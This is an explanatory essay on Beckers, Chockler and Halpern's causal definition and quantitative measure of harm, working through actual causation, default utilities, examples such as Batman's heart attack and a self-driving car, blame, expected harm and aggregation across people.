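# Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's "Quantifying Harm" and causal definitions of harm

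## The problem of defining harm, and the causal models used to solve it

*Quantifying Harm* (2023), by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, proposes a way to measure how much harm an action causes. Its companion, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by the same authors, defines when an action causes harm. Both papers belong to a field between computer science and philosophy in which researchers model a situation as a set of equations and use them to answer questions such as "would this have happened anyway?" Harm is an obvious subject for this approach. Doctors swear to do no harm, the law penalises people for causing it, and the word appears more than 25 times in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act. Yet philosophers have not agreed on a definition that gets the standard test cases right.

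Halpern taught computer science at Cornell University from 1996 and died on 13 February 2026 (Bangs Funeral Home, 2026). Both papers rely on his notion of causation. His work extended well beyond that subject, and his honours included the Gödel Prize, the Dijkstra Prize and the Allen Newell Award (The Cornell Daily Sun, *A Renaissance Man*, 2026). Chockler works at King's College London, and Beckers was at the universities of Tübingen and Munich before he moved to Amsterdam. The three began to look closely at harm partly by chance, after one of them heard a talk by Jonathan Richens, who was working with Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson on a causal definition of harm that became the main rival to theirs.

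*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, the yes-or-no paper, appeared in 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and a longer version followed in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2024. The preprint of *Quantifying Harm* went online on 29 September 2022, at first under the title *A Quantitative Account of Harm*, and a conference version appeared at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in Macao in August 2023. The conference version refers readers to the preprint for part of its comparison with Richens, Beard and Thompson.

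Beckers, Chockler and Halpern split the subject in two because they think it makes sense to ask how much harm occurred only after establishing that some did. The yes-or-no definition needs no probabilities and concerns one person at a time. Regulators need more than that, and the Commission's proposal called for weighing "both the severity of the possible harm and its probability of occurrence". *Quantifying Harm* takes up that task. It first quantifies the harm to one person when everything about the case is known, then introduces uncertainty, and then addresses how to combine the harms to many people.

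### The counterfactual comparative account

Most philosophical discussion of harm starts from the counterfactual comparative account, the view that an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. Beckers and colleagues restate the account as three conditions: the agent does *x* and the outcome is *o*; had the agent done some alternative *x′*, the outcome would have been *o′*; and the person's utility, a number representing how good an outcome is for them, is lower in *o* than in *o′*.

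This definition handles everyday cases well. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg has harmed the pedestrian, who would otherwise have walked home. Applying the definition also doesn't require a list of states that are bad in themselves, since a person can be in quite a good state and still be worse off than they would have been.

In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley raised two objections he thought very serious to the comparative account. One is preemption, where an event causes an outcome that a backup would otherwise have caused. If Batman dies of a heart attack an instant before a cannonball would have killed him, he would have been no better off without the heart attack, so on this account it did him no harm. The other concerns the difference between harming people and merely failing to benefit them. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then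 keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with the gift, but it sounds wrong to say that Batman harmed him.

The account implies that there is no harm in the heart attack case, where there plainly is some, and that there is harm in the golf clubs case, where there seems to be none. Broadening the definition could therefore fix only the first problem, and narrowing it only the second.

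Bradley thought the comparative account was fatally flawed, although de Villiers-Botha (2017) reports in *Harm* that he considered it the most plausible one available. He called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with "other more well-behaved notions". Hanna, in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, defends the comparative account against both objections, but de Villiers-Botha argues that the defence fails. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, hold that the comparative account and its causal competitors all face seemingly fatal counterexamples, and propose their own analysis. The debate over Bradley's scepticism continued in 2025 with *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm*.

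Beckers and colleagues think that Bradley gave up too early, and they have a strong argument on preemption. The same problem arises in defining causation. The philosopher David Lewis used such cases to show that one event can cause another even though the second would have happened anyway, and theorists of causation now universally accept this. They responded by looking for a better definition of causation rather than discarding the concept, and Beckers and colleagues propose using one of the resulting definitions for harm as well. Causation alone does not solve the separate problem of failing to benefit, so they add a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as a harm.

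### Causal models, contexts and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and equations that relate their values. Factors outside the model determine the values of some variables, called exogenous. The rest are endogenous, and each has its own equation that determines its value from those of other variables. A context assigns a value to each exogenous variable. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern consider only models without loops, in which no variable affects itself through a chain of others, so once the context is given, solving the equations in sequence yields a single value for every variable.

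Beckers and colleagues mention a person who promises to water a neighbour's plants but does not. A small model of this case could have three endogenous variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no: *W* for whether the person waters the plants, *R* for whether it rains, and *P* for whether the plants survive. The context determines whether the person remembers the promise and whether it rains, and so fixes *W* and *R*. The plants survive if the person waters them or if it rains, which is written *P* = *W* ∨ *R*. In a context where the person forgets and it does not rain, *W* = 0 and *R* = 0, so *P* = 0 and the plants die.

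To find out what would have happened otherwise, one intervenes on a variable by replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving all the other equations unchanged. Setting *W* to 1 in the dry week gives *P* = 1. This intervention leaves the weather as it was and requires no explanation of how the forgetful person came to remember.

In the dry week, then, the failure to water the plants is a but-for cause of their death, meaning that they would not have died without it. Omissions like this one need no special treatment in this framework, since *W* = 0 is a value like any other. Some philosophers have considered them a special problem for causal definitions of harm.

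### Actual causes

The but-for test fails in cases of preemption. Halpern's 2015 remedy, which he developed in his 2016 book *Actual Causality*, keeps the test but allows some of the other variables to be held at their actual values. Specialists call this the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, after an earlier one that Halpern wrote with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. There are several competing definitions of causation, and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern say that most of their work on harm would hold unchanged under those.

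For harm they use a contrastive form of the definition, because a claim of harm compares what someone did with an alternative, and what came of it with something better. So the thing to define is when "*x* rather than *x′* causes *o* rather than *o′*". Let *X* be the variable for the possible cause, with *x* and *x′* among its values, and let *O* be the variable for the outcome, with *o* and *o′* among its own. A claim of this form is true in a given model and context if three conditions hold:

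- AC1: *X* = *x* and *O* = *o* both actually happen.
- AC2: there is a set of other variables (possibly an empty one) such that, if one holds those variables at their actual values and sets *X* to *x′*, the outcome is *o′*, which differs from *o*.
- AC3: the cause is minimal. If *X* stands for several variables taken together, no smaller selection from them would meet the other conditions.

AC2 is the main condition. When no variables are held fixed, it is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is an actual cause. Holding other variables fixed adds further causes, but those variables can be held only at the values they actually took. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, the failure to water the plants together with the colour of the neighbour's door would count as a cause of the plants' death.

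To apply the definition, one must search for a suitable set of variables to hold fixed, and each variable added to the model doubles the number of possible sets. The problem is intractable in general (DP-complete, in complexity theory), and deciding whether an action caused harm is at least as hard. Beckers and colleagues do not expect this to matter much in practice, because the cases policymakers consider can often be described with a handful of variables, few enough to check every possibility.

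### Batman and the cannonball

In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him had he still been alive. The variables *H*, *C* and *D* stand for the heart attack, the cannonball hitting him and his death, and all three equal 1. Without the heart attack, *D* would still be 1 because of the cannonball, so the but-for test fails and the heart attack does not count as a harm under the comparative account.

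What these three variables leave out is *how* Batman died. The authors therefore add two more: *S*, which is 1 if he dies of the heart attack, and *K*, which is 1 if the cannonball kills him. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the equations are

*S* = *H*

*K* = ¬*S* ∧ *C*

*D* = *S* ∨ *K*

In words, a heart attack stops Batman's heart; the cannonball kills him if it hits him and his heart has not already stopped; and he dies if either of these things kills him. The middle equation carries the order of events, since a cannonball cannot kill a man who is already dead. In the actual case *S* = 1, so *K* = 0 even though *C* = 1. The values in the actual case and under two interventions are these:

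| | *H* | *C* | *S* | *K* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *H* set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *H* set to 0, *K* held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row shows the but-for test. Without the heart attack the backup takes over, *K* changes from 0 to 1, and Batman dies anyway. In the last row *K* is held at 0, its actual value, and Batman lives, which satisfies AC2. AC1 holds because he did have a heart attack and did die, and AC3 holds trivially because the cause has only one part. So the heart attack rather than its absence caused Batman to be dead rather than alive.

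In the last row, a flaming cannonball hits a living man and fails to kill him. Holding *K* at 0 switches off the backup to test whether the heart attack leads to the death by its own route, without predicting that this situation would have happened.

The same method does not make the cannonball a cause. If *C* is set to 0, Batman still dies of the heart attack, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot prevent his death. Preventing it would require setting *S* to 0, but *S* was actually 1. This restriction to actual values distinguishes the event that killed Batman from the one that would have killed him otherwise.

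The analysis depends heavily on including *S* and *K* in the model. With only the three original variables and the equation *D* = *H* ∨ *C*, holding *C* at its actual value of 1 would keep Batman dead whether or not he had the heart attack. The heart attack and the cannonball would together count as a cause, each would be only part of it, and the model would not distinguish them. Beckers and colleagues note that variables for whether Batman is alive at successive moments could also capture the difference. They accept that people can dispute such choices and that using a causal model does not by itself guarantee a single verdict. They claim, however, that the dispute cannot properly begin until someone has written down the causal structure.

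Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also give a more realistic example of preemption. A military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when a rebel group was about to attack the camp and kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so under a but-for test the drone would not be responsible for their deaths.

Some problems in the theory of causation remain unsolved, and they carry over to any definition of harm built on it. Beckers and colleagues give the example of an officer who must decide whether to order two soldiers to shoot a suspected enemy. One soldier is loyal and the other is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders, so exactly one of them will shoot and the victim will die either way. If the officer gives the order, the loyal soldier shoots and the spy does not. Had the order not been given, with the spy's inaction held fixed, the victim would have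 lived, so the order counts as a cause of the death. That seems right. But if the officer gives no order, the spy shoots, and the same reasoning makes the officer's restraint a cause of the death, which is much harder to believe. The two cases have the same causal structure, so no definition that looks only at structure can separate them. A common response is to add norms, for instance by treating an order to kill, but not silence, as a departure from what is normal. Beckers and colleagues leave the problem unsolved because they consider it a problem for causation generally, not for harm.

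## When an action harms someone, and what that settles about accountability

People cause many things that harm nobody, so a definition of harm needs more than a definition of causation. Beckers and colleagues extend a causal model with a utility for each possible outcome, scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and with a default utility. A single variable, *O*, stands for the whole outcome. The utilities are usually those of the affected person, but when a parent refuses a child ice cream, it may make more sense to use the parent's.

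### The three conditions

Suppose the agent does *x* and the outcome is *o*. The action harms the person if there is some alternative action *x′* for which two conditions hold:

- H1: the utility of *o* is lower than the default utility, *d*.
- H2: doing *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than some outcome *o′* that has a higher utility.

The action strictly harms the person if, for the same alternative, a third condition also holds:

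- H3: the outcome that would have followed from *x′* is no worse for the person than *o*.

H2 and H3 can involve different outcomes. The causal test in H2 allows some variables to be held at their actual values, so *o′* may be an outcome that would never have happened. H3 concerns what would have happened with nothing held fixed.

Batman's heart attack meets all three conditions if the default is being alive. It caused his death. Without it, a cannonball would have killed him, which is no worse than dying of the heart attack, so the harm is strict.

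The comparison in H2 is necessary because the default may be unattainable. Without it, any action that causes an outcome below the default would count as harm. Some diseases allow only temporary relief, and it would be odd to say that a surgeon harmed a patient by providing it because the patient is still not healthy. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with an example from the philosophers Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg. Barney has a painful disease. Pill A on Monday will partly cure him, pill A followed by pill B on Tuesday will cure him completely, and without pill A nothing will help. He has the facts wrong, so he takes A and skips B. If the default is a full cure, taking pill A caused an outcome below the default, but it did not harm him, because without it he would have had no cure at all. Skipping pill B meets all three conditions, so the definition counts that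 mistaken decision as the harmful one.

It also matters that H2 requires only *some* alternative. In another of their examples, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. If harm depended only on what he would otherwise have done, the Joker would not have harmed Batman. But he could also have left Batman alone, so H2 holds and the Joker harmed Batman.

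### Choosing the default

When Batman keeps the golf clubs he thought of giving to Robin, H2 holds, since Robin would have been better off with them. Whether Batman harms Robin therefore depends on H1. Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, so Beckers and colleagues set the default at the utility of not having them. Robin's utility equals the default rather than falling below it, so Batman has not harmed him. But if Batman is a professional golfer who has bought Robin, his longtime caddy, a set of clubs at the start of every season, the default is plausibly the utility of having clubs, and keeping them harms Robin.

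In their second example, Batman decides not to tip a waiter. The causal model is the same as for the golf clubs, and the utilities can be the same too. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default is receiving a tip, so Batman harms the waiter. In a European country nobody expects a tip, so he does not harm the waiter there. A definition based only on causes and utilities could not distinguish these cases.

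Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that it can be hard to choose a default in advance, except by picking the one that gives the desired answer. The objection is fair for the golf clubs example, where the main evidence for the default is the feeling that Robin has no complaint. It is weaker for the tipping example, because we can find out what waiters earn and what customers usually do without first deciding whether anyone harmed the waiter.

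Real disputes may provide less basis for choosing a default. Beckers and colleagues imagine an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family points out that a doctor would probably have found the tumour. The hospital answers that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Their dispute is clearer when modelled as a disagreement about the default, but a court would still have to decide who was right.

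One way to avoid the choice is to compare people with how they were before. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends this historical baseline, on which an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off than they were. Michael Rabenberg notes, in a paper also called *Harm*, that Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of this view in 1990 and rejected it in 2011. The view gives the expected verdict on the golf clubs, since Robin loses nothing he had. But the American waiter has no less money after the meal than before it, so it's hard to see how the missing tip could harm him on this view, and the same is true of the caddy who doesn't get his usual clubs. Anyone who thinks these are harms needs a baseline that reflects what people can reasonably expect. The two approaches are not entirely opposed, since Zhou takes no position on the right theory of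 causation, and one could set the default utility at the person's earlier level of well-being where that seems the right comparison.

### The self-driving car

The verdict also depends on which actions the model includes. In a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast-moving river. If the only options are this rescue and no rescue, Veronica did not harm Betty, who would otherwise have drowned. If Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking her arm, the answer depends on the default. The rescue harmed Betty if the default is getting out unhurt, but not if the default is drowning, which Beckers and colleagues consider a defensible choice given her situation.

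Their main example of this kind involves a self-driving car. The car's designers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take control after an alert. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead that it would hit in 8 seconds, so it steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, its driver. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. Bob says the car harmed him, and that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him.

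Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he has the injury from the fence, and 0 if he has the injury from the collision. Let *C* be 1 if the stationary vehicle is there and *F* be 1 if the car steers for the fence. *FH* and *CH* are 1 if it hits the fence and the vehicle respectively. The equations are

*F* = *C*

*FH* = *F*

*CH* = *C* ∧ ¬*FH*

and the outcome *O*, which has the same value as Bob's utility, is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the vehicle and 1 if it hits neither.

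| | *F* | *FH* | *CH* | *O* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *F* set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *F* set to 0, *CH* held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the default is that Bob is unhurt, his actual utility of 0.5 is below it, so H1 holds. H2 also holds because, with *CH* held at its actual value, not steering for the fence leaves him unhurt (last row). So the car harmed Bob. But if the car had done nothing, what would really have happened is worse than hitting the fence (middle row), so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can therefore admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg hold that there is no harm at all in essentially the same case.

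Bob's complaint amounts to adding a third value, *F* = 2, for alerting the driver. If he is right about his driving, this option leads to *O* = 1. Steering into the fence then meets all three conditions when compared with alerting him, so the car strictly harmed him. If he is wrong and would have crashed into the vehicle anyway, alerting him leads to *O* = 0 and the harm is again not strict. A manufacturer might also dispute the default, arguing that with a crash 8 seconds away, the appropriate default was escaping with a minor injury. H1 would then fail and there would be no harm of either kind.

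Beckers and colleagues say their analysis is meant to state precisely where the conflict lies, not to resolve it. This is useful because some of the remaining questions are factual ones that investigators could look into, such as whether Bob could have reacted in time. It is harder to decide which options to count. The car in the example has only two because the manufacturer built it that way. If only those two counted, a company could protect itself from findings of strict harm by giving its cars fewer options. A court examining the car's design, rather than what the car did on the day, would have good reason to include the alert as an option.

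The example also makes H3 look more important than Beckers, Chockler and Halpern suggest. They say that harm and strict harm rarely differ, and *Quantifying Harm* omits H3 for that reason. Yet they also expect situations like Bob's to arise often between autonomous systems and their users, and the distinction matters when a system chooses the lesser of two injuries.

### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues argue that the definition counts too many actions as harmful. In one of their examples, a soldier is drowning in a river while his officer, who has a responsibility to help him if he can, stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

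Let *R* be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, *S₁* and *S₂* be 1 if the first and second sharpshooters fire, and *D* be 1 if the soldier dies. Then

*S₁* = *R*

*S₂* = ¬*R*

*D* = ¬(*R* ∧ ¬*S₁* ∧ ¬*S₂*)

The last equation means that the soldier lives only if the officer rescues him and neither sharpshooter fires.

| | *R* | *S₁* | *S₂* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
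| *R* set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *R* set to 1, *S₁* held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Death has utility 0 and survival has utility 1. The default must be above 0, since otherwise even the sharpshooter who killed the soldier would not have harmed him, so H1 holds. The last row satisfies H2 because a rescue would have saved the soldier if we hold the first sharpshooter's inaction fixed. So the officer harmed the soldier by staying on the bank, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

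H3 doesn't help. The soldier would also have died if the officer had attempted a rescue, and that outcome is no worse than what happened, so the harm is strict. Richens and colleagues suggest that strict harm is unaffected by holding variables fixed and that it largely agrees with their definition, but their own example shows otherwise. On their definition the officer did no harm, because the outcome would have been the same. Tightening H3 so that the alternative has to be strictly better wouldn't work either. The officer's harm would no longer be strict, but neither would the harm from Batman's heart attack, since he too would have died anyway.

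Beckers and colleagues respond only briefly, in the 2024 journal version of their paper, where they mention the example as a more complicated variant of the case of the officer and the spy, which they set aside. The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* compares the two definitions again but does not discuss the example. The response is partly reasonable, since the verdict does come from the causal test in H2. But appealing to norms, which might settle the spy case, looks less promising here, because the officer on the riverbank is supposed to help, so if anything his inaction departs from the norm.

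The verdict is perhaps less absurd than it sounds, because the second sharpshooter did fire in response to the officer's inaction. Still, most people would probably sooner say that the officer failed to save the soldier, or could not have saved him, than that he harmed him.

### Harm, blame and responsibility

Beckers and colleagues answer some of the other counterexamples more generally, by arguing that Richens and colleagues confuse harm with blame. In one counterexample, Batman again keeps his golf clubs, but this time, unknown to him, a thief is planning to rob Robin and would not dare to if Robin were holding a club. The thief robs Robin. If the default is that Robin has no clubs and is not robbed, he ends up worse off than the default, and he would have been better off with the clubs. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, Batman therefore harmed him. Richens and colleagues think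 that Batman merely failed to benefit him, as in the original story. Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman harmed Robin but deny that this implies any blame, since forest fires also cause harm and nobody holds them morally responsible.

Beckers and colleagues say much the same about a theft. Alice takes money from Bob's account, and a colleague who notices gives him the same amount. Bob ends up where he started, so if that is the default, Alice did not harm him. Richens and colleagues reply that stealing from someone is harmful whether or not somebody else makes up the loss. Beckers and colleagues regard that as a judgement about whether Alice acted wrongly.

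Separating harm from blame makes the definition easier to defend but limits what a finding of harm can settle. If Batman can harm Robin through an entirely innocent decision, a regulator needs some test beyond harm to decide whom to penalise. *Quantifying Harm* leaves a combined theory of harm and blame to future work.

Chockler and Halpern had already proposed part of such a test in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), which made responsibility a matter of degree. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that person's action. When a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1, since any one of them could have changed the result. When the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. A person's degree of blame is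 the degree of responsibility they should have expected before acting, given what they believed. Batman had no idea that a thief was waiting, so his blame for the robbery is close to zero.

Even so, an officer who knew about both sharpshooters would receive some blame for the death, because the measure is based on causation. A later proposal, made by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner in 2018, handles this case better. It compares how likely the agent thought the outcome was under the chosen action and under the alternatives. This officer would have expected the soldier to die either way, so his blame is zero.

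The law need not assign responsibility according to causal contribution. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland recommended that when a self-driving car crashes, the manufacturer rather than the driver should be legally responsible. Under such a rule, Bob's driving skill might affect whether the car strictly harmed him, but it wouldn't make him liable.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not define "harm", although the Commission's 2021 proposal reported that stakeholders thought a definition was important. Beckers and colleagues cite this as a reason for their work. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and its preamble mentions physical, psychological, societal and economic harm. Its rules on serious incidents cover malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to someone's death. None of this specifies what to compare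 an outcome with, or what counts as causing it when a backup would have had the same effect. Conditions like H1 and H2 could answer both questions, but only if regulators or courts also chose the defaults.

### What an AI system expects

If blame depends on what an agent believed, blaming an AI system requires a way to find out what it believed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) investigate how much an observer can learn about a system's beliefs from its behaviour. They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and they define its beliefs as the probabilities that this model implies. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the system was trained. They define harm comparatively, as the probability that someone does badly under the system's decision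 but would have done well under a baseline decision.

Even with these generous assumptions, behaviour determines only a range for the harm that the system believes it causes. The reason is that an observer can see how often each decision succeeds, but never how the same person would have fared under both. Suppose that 70% of patients recover with the baseline treatment and 60% recover with the one the system chooses. The chosen treatment must harm at least 10% of patients, to account for the difference. It could harm as many as 40%, if everyone who fails to recover with it would have recovered with the baseline. A system that predicts both recovery rates correctly could believe any figure in between. (The inequality printed in the paper gives different limits, apparently by mistake: it bounds how often both decisions would succeed.)

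Bellot and colleagues put the result more strongly in their introduction, writing that an AI's perception of harm provably cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone. This is true of the exact figure, but behaviour can still narrow it to an informative range. In the example above, the observer can be sure that the system expects to harm at least one patient in ten. Bellot and colleagues find that an observer can infer less about fairness, because any behaviour is compatible with the system believing that a person would have fared the same as a member of another group, such as another race or gender. Harm can be just as hard to infer. If both treatments had a recovery rate of 60%, the system would behave the same whether it believed that it harmed nobody or 40% of its patients.

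## Measuring harm to one person, under uncertainty and across many people

Knowing only whether an action harms someone doesn't much help a person choose between two actions that both harm people. *Quantifying Harm* therefore turns H1 and H2 into a numerical measure of harm, starting with one person and a known context.

### The amount of harm

Suppose that doing *x* rather than some alternative *x′* caused outcome *o* rather than *o′*. With *u* for utility and *d* for the default utility, the harm relative to that alternative is

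max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o′*)) − *u*(*o*))

The harm that *x* caused is the largest value of this quantity across all pairs of *x′* and *o′* that pass the causal test. If no pair passes, the harm is 0.

The last term, *u*(*o*), is the utility the person actually got. The formula subtracts it from the utility of the better outcome, but caps that utility at the default. If someone ends up at 0.3, could have had 0.9 and has a default of 0.6, the harm is 0.3, not 0.6. The outer "max" keeps the result from going below zero. The harm is positive exactly when H1 and H2 both hold.

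Alice's restaurant bill comes to $100. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and since a 20% tip is customary, the default is 0.2. Alice can tip only in cash, and she has $5 with no way to get more. If she leaves all $5, the waiter ends up well below the default, but the harm is 0 because she could not have given him more. If she leaves $1, the harm is min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had $30, the same $1 tip would cause a harm of 0.19, and any tip of $20 or more would cause none, although only the full $30 would maximise the waiter's utility.

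Alice's lack of cash keeps her from counting as having harmed the waiter only because the model starts when the bill arrives. If the model included her earlier choice to go out with $5 rather than $20, that choice would have harmed the waiter by 0.15.

The formula has a more serious problem with the self-driving car. Steering into the fence leaves Bob at 0.5, and the causal test compares this with the outcome in which he is unhurt, so with a default of 1 the harm is 0.5. If the car does nothing, Bob ends up at 0, and the best alternative is the fence, at 0.5. The harm is again 0.5, although doing nothing leaves Bob much worse off. If the injury from the fence were slightly worse, with a utility of 0.4, steering would do a harm of 0.6 and doing nothing a harm of only 0.4, so a car programmed to minimise harm would drive into the stationary vehicle.

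This happens because the formula compares steering with an outcome that would never have occurred. H3 would prevent it, since steering is not a strict harm, and Beckers and colleagues mention that the amount could be set to 0 whenever H3 fails. That rule would be safer for a car like Bob's.

Richens and colleagues use the reimbursed theft to show that the cap can also make the formula miss a loss. Suppose Bob started with $100 and lost $40, utility is measured in dollars, and the default is 100. If we hold the colleague's $40 gift fixed, Bob would have had $140 without the theft. The formula caps this at the default of 100, which is what he has now, so the harm is 0. To get a harm of 40, the default would have to be at least 140, and a larger theft would require a higher one. A default that depends on how much the thief took is hard to defend.

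One reply is to measure the outcome before the colleague steps in, when Bob has $60. The harm is then 40, which is the expected answer, but the formula doesn't specify when to measure.

### Uncertain outcomes

People usually have to act without knowing the context. The simplest way to allow for this is to calculate the expected harm, by multiplying the harm in each context by that context's probability and adding up the results.

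In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, a doctor can prescribe medication, which keeps the patient stable at a utility of 0.5, or operate. Surgery cures the patient completely, with a utility of 1, but has a probability *p* of killing them, with a utility of 0. If *p* is 5%, the figures are:

| | Medication | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Expected harm, default 1 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
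| Expected harm, default 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 |

A default of 1 suits a patient who regards anything short of normal health as unacceptable, and it favours surgery. A default of 0.5 suits one who has taken the medication for years and got used to it, and it favours medication. (The paper gives the harms under the first default as 0.5 and *p*, which are simply the shortfalls from the default. The formula gives 0.5(1 − *p*) and 0.5*p*, because it compares each outcome with what the other option would have done for the same patient. The ranking is the same. In the sentence on the second default, the paper labels both options as medication by mistake.)

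Beckers, Chockler and Halpern think this captures a sensible idea, that one should not risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. But the rule applies however small the risk is. With a default of 0.5, it would favour medication even if surgery killed one patient in a million and cured all the others, a choice few patients would want their doctor to make.

Some evidence suggests that people judge outcomes against a default that varies with the situation. Beckers and colleagues cite an experiment by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently between identical gambles depending on whether the experimenters presented the setting as low-value or high-value. Rigoli and colleagues explained this as a change in utilities, but a change in the default would fit the results equally well.

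### Driving speed and tiny risks

Expected harm can also conflict with what people choose. Suppose driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million chance of a fatal accident on each trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. A driverless car manufacturer must decide how fast its cars should go, and most people prefer to travel at the limit even when they know these figures. *Quantifying Harm* assigns a utility of 1 to arriving quickly, 0.9 to arriving slowly and −1,000,000 to dying.

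Three contexts matter. In almost all cases the driver survives at either speed. With a probability of one in two million the driver dies only at the higher speed, and with the same probability the driver dies at both. If the default is 1, the expected harm works out as follows:

- At the limit, the only harm comes from deaths that the lower speed would have prevented. Each is a harm of about 1,000,000, and multiplying by one in two million gives 0.5.
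- At the lower speed, nearly every trip does a harm of 0.1 through the delay, so the expected harm is about 0.1.

Minimising expected harm therefore favours the slower car, and maximising expected utility does too. To match people's preference, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use probability weighting, which applies a function *w* to each probability. If *w* turns one in two million into 0 and a near-certain probability into 1, driving at the limit has a weighted harm of 0 and the slower speed has a weighted harm of 0.1, so the ranking reverses.

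The same people may give too much weight to other small risks. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in 1979 that highly unlikely events are "either neglected or overweighted". A common explanation is that people neglect rare dangers when they judge from their own experience, in which the danger has never happened, and exaggerate them when they judge from a description. A recent bad experience can also lead people to exaggerate a danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which according to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer caused a significant net increase in deaths.

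That case shows that a weighting function can describe people's choices without justifying them. Beckers and colleagues suspect that neglecting the risk of driving may be partly reasonable, because people value driving as part of a normal life and accept higher risks for it. This may be a fair defence of an individual driver, but it is a weaker one for a manufacturer. Over a billion trips, cars driving at the speed limit would kill about 1,000 people and slower cars about 500, and a function that turns each risk into 0 gives the extra 500 deaths no weight.

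The preference for speed also does not prove that people weight probabilities, because the value of −1,000,000 for a death is an assumption. If a death were instead assigned a value between about −200,000 and 0, driving at the limit would minimise expected harm without any weighting.

The definition also applies *w* to the probability of each context separately, so the measured harm depends on how finely the modeller divides up the contexts. A detailed model might have millions of contexts, each with a tiny probability. If *w* turns tiny probabilities into 0, it would reduce the measured harm to 0, even when harm was almost certain. Combining the contexts that lead to the same harm before applying *w* would avoid this.

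### Adding up harm to many people

The simplest way to measure harm to a population is to add up the harm to each person, assuming that a harm of 1 to one person counts the same as a harm of 1 to another. Beckers and colleagues argue that, with suitable defaults, even this method avoids a well-known problem with maximising total utility. Billy, who is healthy, walks past a hospital where five patients will die unless each receives a different organ. Killing Billy for his organs would increase total utility, because five people would live and one would die. But if the default for everyone is to continue in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody.

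This works only if the patients' "current state of health" includes the fact that they are about to die. If their default is instead to stay alive as they are now, their deaths are worse than that default, and using Billy's organs would have prevented them. Leaving Billy alone then harms five people, and adding up the harms favours killing him.

A puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross involves three events:

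- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people have moderate headaches.
- Five million people each run a one in a million risk of dying.

Norcross argues that most people think the single death is worse than any number of headaches. The headaches seem worse than the risks, since people with headaches will risk the drive to a pharmacy for tablets. The risks seem worse than the death when they come from a poisonous gas spreading through a city. These judgments form a circle in which each event is worse than the next.

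Beckers, Chockler and Halpern reply that there is no circle, because driving and the gas are different cases. People know driving from experience and treat its risk as zero, while the gas is new and frightening, so they exaggerate its risk. This is convincing about driving. The gas case can be explained without probability weighting, since five million risks of one in a million amount to five expected deaths, which is worse than one death. Probability weighting cannot explain why no number of headaches should outweigh a death, because the headaches and the death are both certain.

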